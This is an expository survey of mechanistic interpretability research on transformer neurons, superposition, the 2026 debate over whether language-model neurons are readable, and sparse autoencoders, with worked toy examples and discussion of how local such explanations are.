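# Explaining large language models: local accounts of neurons and circuits, and what a general theory of deep learning would need

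## Neurons, features and training: what has to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function does its task well. The resulting network may write code or translate novels, although no person worked out how it should. Two kinds of research try to explain such networks. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained network for the parts that cause its behaviour. Deep learning theory tries to derive the result of training from its set-up. Interpretability researchers can often say what one part of one network does, but seldom why training produced that part or whether another network would contain it. Theorists study those questions, but have answered them mostly for systems far simpler than a language model.

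### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that makes its parts easier to study. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table then supplies each token's vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it.

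The layers alternate between two types. Attention layers move information between positions. They consist of heads, each of which assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feedforward layers, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

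The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no computing of its own. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so an account of language models that omits them leaves out most of the network.

### One neuron

An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. In GPT-like models each neuron takes the stream x at one position, after a rescaling step, and multiplies it entry by entry with the neuron's own input weights w. It adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, which flattens strongly negative values to almost nothing:

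a = σ(w · x + b)

The single number a is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has what Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call an output vector, u. The layer multiplies u by a and adds the product to the stream, so the contribution of a layer with n neurons is

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

After training, w, b and u are the same for every text, and only a varies from token to token. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each pair of w and u works like an entry in a memory, where w matches a pattern in the text and u stands for the tokens likely to follow it.

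Suppose, for example, that neuron 1,204 in layer 9 of a small language model has an activation of about 3 on the word "degrees" in weather reports and near zero on most other tokens. Suppose also that its output vector points in a direction that raises the probability of "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit". At "degrees" in a weather report, the neuron adds about three times that vector to the stream, and on most other tokens it adds almost nothing.

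The stream is a sum, so the input to this weather neuron splits into terms, one for each earlier component. An earlier neuron with activation a′ and output vector u′ contributes a′ (w · u′), apart from the rescaling. The product w · u′ measures how strongly the earlier neuron drives the later one, and anyone with the weights can compute it. Knittel and Pfister computed it for GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5 and found that most of the products were close to zero. When they kept a small set of earlier neurons and attention outputs and replaced all the others with their average values, the activation of the neuron under study barely changed.

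That is encouraging for anyone who wants to take a network apart, but neurons have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Many researchers believe that networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly (superposition).

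Neurons are still natural units of study in one respect, because the curve σ acts on each activation separately and so fixes the axes. In the residual stream, one could rotate the axes, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same network back, so a single entry has no special meaning. How much fixed axes help in studying neurons is an open question. Researchers moved away from single neurons for some years, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is one of several recent works to return to them.

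### Training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients that together make up a deep learning system. The architecture is the formula into which the weights go, such as the transformer just described. The data are the examples. The objective, or loss, is a number L that measures how badly the network does on the data; for a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The learning rule prescribes how to choose the starting weights and how to change them. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule is

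θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all weights after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. Developers of large models use refinements of this rule and compute each step from a sample of the data.

The update for a single neuron is short enough to write out. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer, at one position in the text. A small push to the stream in the direction −g would then lower the loss. Since the neuron adds a u to the stream, the chain rule of calculus gives

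change in u = −η × sum of a g

change in w = −η × sum of σ′ (u · g) x

where σ′ is the slope of the curve σ at the neuron's current input, and the sums run over all positions in the training sample. For the weather neuron the upper line has a plain meaning. Wherever the neuron is active, "Celsius" comes next and the model gave "Celsius" too low a probability, u turns a little towards a direction that makes "Celsius" more likely.

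Each step is easy to follow, but the steps do not readily add up to an explanation. The change in u depends on a, which depends on w, and the change in w depends on u. Both changes depend on g, which depends on the weights of every later layer, and all of these weights change at the same step. Why neuron 1,204 rather than neuron 1,205 came to handle temperatures depends on their starting weights, which were drawn at random from the same distribution, and on every update since.

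Researchers who have the weights and the training set-up can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and can repeat a run with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than lack of access, because the dynamics are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and no one has yet found a simple description of natural data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers to a physicist who can see and move every particle but still cannot explain the weather.

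### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers describe networks at a higher level than single weights by using two notions, features and circuits, which took their current form in work on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature in its glossary as any function that assigns one number to each input. The paper claims that the features that matter in a network correspond to directions, meaning that the strength of a feature is v · h, where h is the list of activations in a layer and v is a fixed vector. A single neuron is the special case in which v has one non-zero entry. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron that detects curves in images draws on simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and the positive weights between them lie along the shape of the curve.

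In everyday use, "feature" has a looser meaning, a property of the input that the network represents internally, but there is no agreed formal definition. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count how to define it among the field's most significant open questions, and Simon and colleagues include it in their list of problems for theorists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophical work, offer a partial test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if the pattern can misrepresent. For example, if the weather neuron's activation can misrepresent, copying it into a sentence about triangles should be able to make the model continue "an angle of 30 degrees" with "Celsius".

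Four working assumptions support most of this research, in the list that Simon and colleagues give:

- Linearity: features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, on which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, on which all are. The weak version has good support, and for some models researchers have shown the strong one to be false.
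- Locality: a feature or circuit sits in a particular subset of the network's components. Some evidence points the other way, since representations in language models may extend over several layers.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit is active, or matters, on only a small fraction of inputs. Methods that search for features often rely on this, although a sparser description is not always easier to understand.
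- Compositionality: complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones, as the curve detector does from its predecessors.

Simon and colleagues think a theory of training should derive or refute all four claims, starting from the data and the learning rule. At present the claims are working assumptions that have had considerable success.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow philosophers' terms to set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

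A model-level explanation accounts for the probabilities the network produces, not for the surrounding software that picks a token from those probabilities, calls tools or runs the model several times. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really there, whereas an "epistemic" one may use a convenient fiction as long as it helps someone to predict. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps. Saying that the weather neuron's activation correlates with the word "Celsius", or that the neuron is there to handle temperatures, is not enough. A falsifiable explanation is one that some observation could prove wrong. Olah and colleagues give a good example of such a test, in which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

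Ayonrinde and Jaburi also contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with explanation by general laws. An account that derived the weather neuron from a law of training would be of the second kind. A mechanistic explanation can therefore meet all four conditions without explaining how the neuron arose.

They also require an explanation to be faithful, which means that its intermediate steps must match the network's activations at each layer, as must its final output match the network's output. They define faithfulness over a chosen distribution of data, so even a perfect score is limited to that distribution, among other restrictions.

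### Four ways to be local

An explanation is local if researchers have shown it to hold only within some limit, such as one component, set of inputs, trained model or moment in training. An explanation of the weather neuron can be limited in each of these ways. This sense of "local" differs from the assumption of locality above, which concerns where in a network a mechanism sits.

The researcher knows what one component, neuron 1,204, does but may still not know how the model as a whole completes a temperature, because forty other neurons and several attention heads could be adding similar vectors. Deleting the neuron and watching the output does not show how much it contributes either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads, to a degree that varied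 with the input.

An explanation may hold only for the kind of inputs it was tested on. The researcher tested the neuron on weather reports, and its activation may follow a different pattern on school geometry or university prospectuses, which are also full of "degrees". This has happened with real networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people looked at the text examples that most strongly activated given directions in the language model BERT and wrote down what each direction meant. With examples from a different dataset, they came to very different meanings for the same direction. The narrowest explanations cover a single output, which is what "local" meant in much of the older interpretability literature.

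Suppose neuron 1,204 of a trained model responds to temperature, and the developers train the model again on the same data from different random weights. Neuron 1,204 of the new network will probably do something else, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. In the new network, a different neuron might respond to temperature, five neurons might do so together, or the response might not belong to any particular neurons. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five senses in which two networks could have the "same" mechanism. The mechanisms may agree in function, in their position in the network, in when they develop during training, in their relations to other components, or in the region of weight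 space they occupy.

Trott then compared attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models (14 to 410 million weights). The heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied considerably more. The study measured where the heads attend, which does not fully establish what they do, and heads this simple and useful are a favourable case for finding regularities across models. Still, it shows that the time at which a type of head emerges can generalise across runs and models even when its position depends on the particular network.

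The researcher studied the model at one moment of training, using either the final weights or a copy saved partway through. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 Python constructs through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B on two trillion tokens. For the 16 constructs where the grammar fixes the next token, the model's loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Yet for all 169, the set of neurons that carried the construct was still changing at the last checkpoint. Removing the sets measured at 84 billion tokens from the final model did not do distinguishably more damage than removing neurons at random. If the weather neuron behaves like this, a correct description of it may be out of date some thousands of steps later, even though the model still completes temperatures just as well. Wilam's run used a constant learning rate. Developers commonly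 lower the rate towards the end, which ought to slow the turnover, so the result may overstate how unsettled a finished model is.

Neuron-level findings can be local in all of these ways even when something at a higher level is stable. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carries out remained fairly constant across training and model size, although the circuit's components changed. If an explanation fails to transfer, it may have used the wrong unit of analysis, and a more general explanation may still exist.

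### Two questions for any account

Because four limits apply, whether an account holds beyond the place where researchers found it rarely has a yes-or-no answer. An account of the weather neuron might hold for new inputs but fail in a retrained network. Or it might hold in every retrained network as a description of what the layers compute, but fail as a description of neurons. Olah and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

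Predicting before training which features will appear and which will not is much harder, and a description of a trained network, however good, does not provide such a prediction. To forecast the weather neuron, a researcher would have to start from the text corpus, the transformer design, the loss and the learning rule, and predict that a feature for temperature units will form, roughly when, and at what frequency of weather reports in the corpus it would fail to form. Predicting absences matters because they are hard to establish by inspection. A researcher who finds no feature for angles in the small model cannot tell whether training never produced one, whether it is spread thinly over many neurons, or whether the test sentences were the wrong ones. Only an account of the training process could rule the feature out. Simon and colleagues, who propose the name "learning mechanics" for such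 a theory, observe that interpretability research has mostly described what networks learn and has done less to explain how and why the mechanisms form.

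## Reading single neurons: from the cat-and-car neuron to the language models of 2026

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, and did much to persuade researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Olah and colleagues described a related case in *Zoom In*, a circuit in which the signal from a car neuron seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They could interpret almost nothing in the deepest layers.

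"Polysemantic" describes an observation. Superposition is one explanation of it: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* keeps the two ideas apart and gives three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, x₁ and x₂, with activations

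a₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and a₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and the two features' directions are at right angles. A researcher who looked at either neuron alone would see it respond to two unrelated features.

For interpretability, superposition was the more discouraging explanation. If a network represents cats and cars with the same neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, it could equally well have paired cats with bridges, and we learn almost nothing from the pairing about how the network works.

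### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show when sharing pays. The input is a list x of n features. The network compresses it to m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with some probability and otherwise takes a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance. Because the researchers generated the features themselves, they knew exactly what there was to find, which nobody knows for a language model.

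The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden number. The first feature, x₁, is how strongly a passage concerns temperatures, and the second, x₂, is how strongly it concerns angles. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other.

The network can ignore angles, with W = [1, 0]. Then h equals x₁ and the network recovers temperatures perfectly. For angles it can do no better than to output their average, p/2, every time. The expected squared error is the variance of x₂:

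p/3 − p²/4

Or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. Now h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If a passage concerns only angles, at strength 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is exactly right. Errors arise only when both features are present. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6 on average, there are two errors, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is

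p²/3

Sharing gives a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. For p = 0.1 the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, because a better choice of b could reduce the loss from sharing further. Sharing helps here only because of the ReLU. Without it, a passage about angles alone would wrongly produce a negative temperature, and storing the features in opposite directions at the same strength would give twice the loss of ignoring one of them.

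The same comparison predicts which features the network keeps. Give angles an importance of I and leave temperatures at 1. Ignoring angles then costs I(p/3 − p²/4), sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, and sharing wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

When angles are a tenth as important as temperatures, the limit is p = 0.16. The better network therefore represents angles if each feature turns up in one passage in ten, but leaves them out if each turns up in one in three.

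Elhage and colleagues checked a calculation of this kind by training networks over a grid of importances (from 0.1 to 10) and frequencies, ten networks at each point. The results matched the theory, with sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network does not learn the extra feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it a dimension of its own. In a larger version, with 20 features of declining importance and five hidden dimensions, networks trained on dense features kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first as opposite pairs and beginning with the less important ones. With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the networks stored almost exactly two features per dimension over a wide range of frequencies.

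This is a small theory that predicts, from the data and the loss, which features a network will contain and which it will lack. The calculation finds the arrangement with the lowest loss, but gradient descent may not reach it. When Elhage and colleagues put five features into two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the best result. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For instance, the hidden number h does not pass through a curve σ, so it is more like an entry of the residual stream than an MLP neuron.

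*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) builds on this difference. Linsefors expects the kind of compression seen in toy models to occur in the residual stream, where many components share few dimensions. She does not expect it in the neurons, where compression is less necessary and interference everywhere would add too much noise. One model could therefore have both readable neurons and a crowded residual stream.

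### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Meanwhile, attempts to read neurons directly were going badly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), the BERT study mentioned earlier, found that people gave the same direction different meanings depending on the dataset they looked at. Even a neat description of a neuron might therefore be an accident of the examples.

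Two studies from 2023 gave further evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe another's neurons, and by their most generous measure they could interpret about 1.7% of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric that ran up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for a wider audience, called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed decomposing groups of neurons into learned features instead. Much of the field then adopted this approach, mostly using sparse autoencoders.

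A more general problem with neurons was that researchers had found better axes for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image network AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network did, and people found them harder to understand.

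### The cat-and-car neuron reread

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 that he had published with Olah. He had by then joined Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and he called the essay a working hypothesis.

Nick Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone describes his method in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Earlier researchers relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. Cats and dogs are very common in InceptionV1's training photographs, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which raised the activation but were not what the neuron mainly responds to. Cammarata constrained the program to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce,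 and he also looked at what lowers the neuron's value. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

That is better evidence than a story about what cats and cars have in common, because the V-shape hypothesis applies to images that played no part in the original puzzle. The original reading of the circuit with the dog neurons failed in a similar way. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. If the network had been spreading the car signal across unrelated neurons, some later neuron should have recovered it from their combined activity, but Cammarata found none that did. He knows of no other published circuit of the required form.

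Cammarata blames the old architecture for the deepest layers still being hard to interpret. He retrained the network with standard later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, a small network might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had several specific neurons.

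In the harshest test, which Leiphone reports, he cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although superposition theory would lead one to expect each to mix unrelated features. One of them had taken over the work of ten curve detectors that had covered different angles. The network had merged related features into a broader one, which the toy model could not do because its features were independent by construction. When the toy model ran short of dimensions, it could only drop a feature or make unrelated features share a dimension.

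### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata calls his alternative to superposition recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then extends during training to neighbouring patterns, and then to neighbours of those. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but following it through training would show a reason for each step.

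A long enough chain can connect almost anything, which weakens this idea. Leiphone's example links yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Unless a researcher defines in advance what counts as a neighbour, it is hard to imagine a neuron that would refute the hypothesis.

The idea can still be tested on saved copies of a model from different points in training, which should show the offshoots appearing in order, each next to something the neuron already responded to. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they did grow into adjacent territory. Another test would be to retrain from different random weights. If superposition is right and pairings are arbitrary, cats and cars should share a neuron in one run and not in the next. If pairings follow similarities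 in the data, the same pairings should recur more often than by chance.

### What share of neurons is readable?

The most quoted figures for language models come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

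A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the GPT-like neurons described earlier, only positive activations matter much. Qwen, Llama and most other recent models use neurons with an extra factor, called a gate:

a = σ(r · x) × (w · x)

Here r is a second list of input weights. The product can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds the reverse of its output vector u to the stream. Counting each sign separately is reasonable, but it makes the total look cleaner. A neuron that responded to temperatures when positive and to angles when negative would count as two clean poles, each with one feature, even though it would be storing two features just as the toy model does. A high share of clean poles therefore cannot by itself rule out this kind of superposition.

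Cammarata notes that the figure also depends on other choices. He describes a neuron that activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it counts as responding to one thing or several depends on how weak an activation is included. The same neuron also activated on some apparently unrelated passages because it was predicting the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. He advises readers to treat the percentage as a rough indication of the regime a network is in. The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 are also not directly comparable, since the models, the tools and the criterion all changed.

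Some published neurons respond to subjects that seem unrelated. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into narrower subunits, describes three neurons in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, the highest of the three, so a good score does not guarantee that a neuron has one recognisable subject. The splits do not show whether a chain of generalisation connects web styling with conversation.

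### Testing neurons by what they do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, is the technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers identified three ways neurons could have proved unworkable as units of study and tested each.

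The model depended little on its many weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every pass through the model raised the loss by 2.9%, which would take a loss of 2 to about 2.06. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A neuron might also have had too many roles to describe. Tigges and colleagues judged roles by circuits more than by the subject of the text. They traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

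This is partly a change of question. Earlier researchers asked whether the texts that activate a neuron share a subject, and the answer depends on what counts as a subject. Two passages about different subjects can count as one mode if the model handles them through the same connections.

Descriptions might, finally, have been too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which another model then used in three tasks:

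- Detection: the judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Simulation: the model predicted the activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at most restore. This holds for strong activations.
- Synthesis: the model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

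The simulation result is the most informative, because a wrong description would not repair the damage. The synthesis result is also unlikely to occur by chance. The 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text seldom mentions degrees of any kind. A judge given the description "temperature" would do very well on the weather neuron even if that neuron fired just as strongly on degrees in geometry lessons. Passages chosen to resemble the true cases would make a harder test.

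inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined the 92.2%. The model also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. With its neurons included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together improves this, and 12% are enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

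inneratom-ai then applied that 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In every family of dense models, those without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So a single token in the largest model involves some 286,000 neurons, each of which may be perfectly readable. The study measured sparsity alone and did not test whether the neurons had one main job.

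Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two such models, expert neurons activated most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but much of this selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens among the experts. When a standard clustering program grouped the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

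### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as what makes it fire. Both were at Anthropic, Shone as part of its fellows programme, so the study was done outside Goodfire, at a company that had earlier argued for moving on from neurons. They tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

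Their leading example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely both in a prompt about password cracking (for the program John the Ripper) and in one about the fourth Gospel (for the evangelist). It looks polysemantic if one considers only the topics of the two prompts. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, did not mention John.

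A neuron has only one output vector. If it served two unrelated purposes, that vector would have to point partly towards each, and every firing would add both concepts, one of them as noise. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once and found them in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against the idea that unrelated outputs routinely share a neuron. However, the figure is a proportion of occasions, not of neurons, and it concerns only outputs. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" is not enough to predict the contexts in which it will do so, and the neuron is still polysemantic by the older definition, which concerns inputs.

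Shone and Dunlap also answered two further objections to reading single neurons. Earlier researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Others had found that facts are spread over many neurons. This is still true, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

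Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering result is useful evidence about interpretability because steering fails if the description of what a neuron adds is wrong.

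### Which texts, and whose interest

None of these results settles the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's detailed work but asks which prompts and documents it rests on. Researchers want interpretability largely to anticipate how models will behave in unusual situations, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations. The post suggests testing patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, rare tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

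The objection leaves open whether the descriptions fail on such texts. Researchers could test this with existing tools and fairly little effort by writing the descriptions from one corpus and scoring them on a very different one. The simulation task would suit this test well. A description of the weather neuron written from news articles should also predict the neuron's activations on a geometry textbook. If the score fell sharply there, it would mean that the neuron is legible only on familiar text.

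*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three established researchers who were unimpressed by the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three commented before the two November papers supplied most of the measurements. Hilton's figure is also compatible in principle with Cammarata's, because one can label most of a machine's parts while understanding little of how it works.

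Goodfire stands to gain from the claim that models are easy to read. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to replication by others than to its own percentages. Shone and Dunlap's results provide some replication, though they used a different model and a different measure. Nobody outside the company has yet repeated the count behind the 90%.

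### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Even an accurate description of every neuron in a large model would cover only when each neuron fires and what it adds, not how the weights produce that result. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of when individual weights matter. It found them for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in transformers trained to have very few such weights, but for almost none of the weights in ordinary dense models.

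Groups of neurons also carry out much of what a model does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* cites a finding that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B carry out addition in base 10, both in plain sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Correctly describing each of the 28 neurons would not explain how they add, because the method lies in how they combine. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

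The descriptions would also apply to only one set of weights. Recursive generalisation does explain how neurons develop, and in this respect it goes further than most interpretability research. But it works backwards from a finished neuron. Someone who knew that a neuron responds to "iy" early in training could not use recursive generalisation to predict that the neuron would next respond to "do it yourself", or that any neuron would start with "iy".

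The absence of a neuron for a feature would remain as ambiguous as before, and Cammarata's compressed layer adds another possible explanation. If no neuron in the complete list responds to angles alone, the network may have merged angles with temperatures in one broad neuron for "degrees". The toy model's makers can determine which features are absent, but only because they chose the features, their frequencies and their importance beforehand. Nobody has such a list of features for a language model.

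## Sparse autoencoders: features found by a second network

Around 2023, researchers who had given up on single neurons tried to list a model's features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The researchers wanted to undo superposition, on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token.

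### Encoder, decoder and loss

To train an SAE, researchers fix the weights of a language model and record the list of activations x at one layer for millions or billions of tokens. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry i is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the entries' directions in those proportions:

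x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to reduce the average over all tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each direction dᵢ has length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

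The dictionary usually has many times more entries than x has numbers, so many combinations would rebuild x equally well, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them. In the Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) considered more powerful methods of finding sparse combinations. They chose the simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself could not access.

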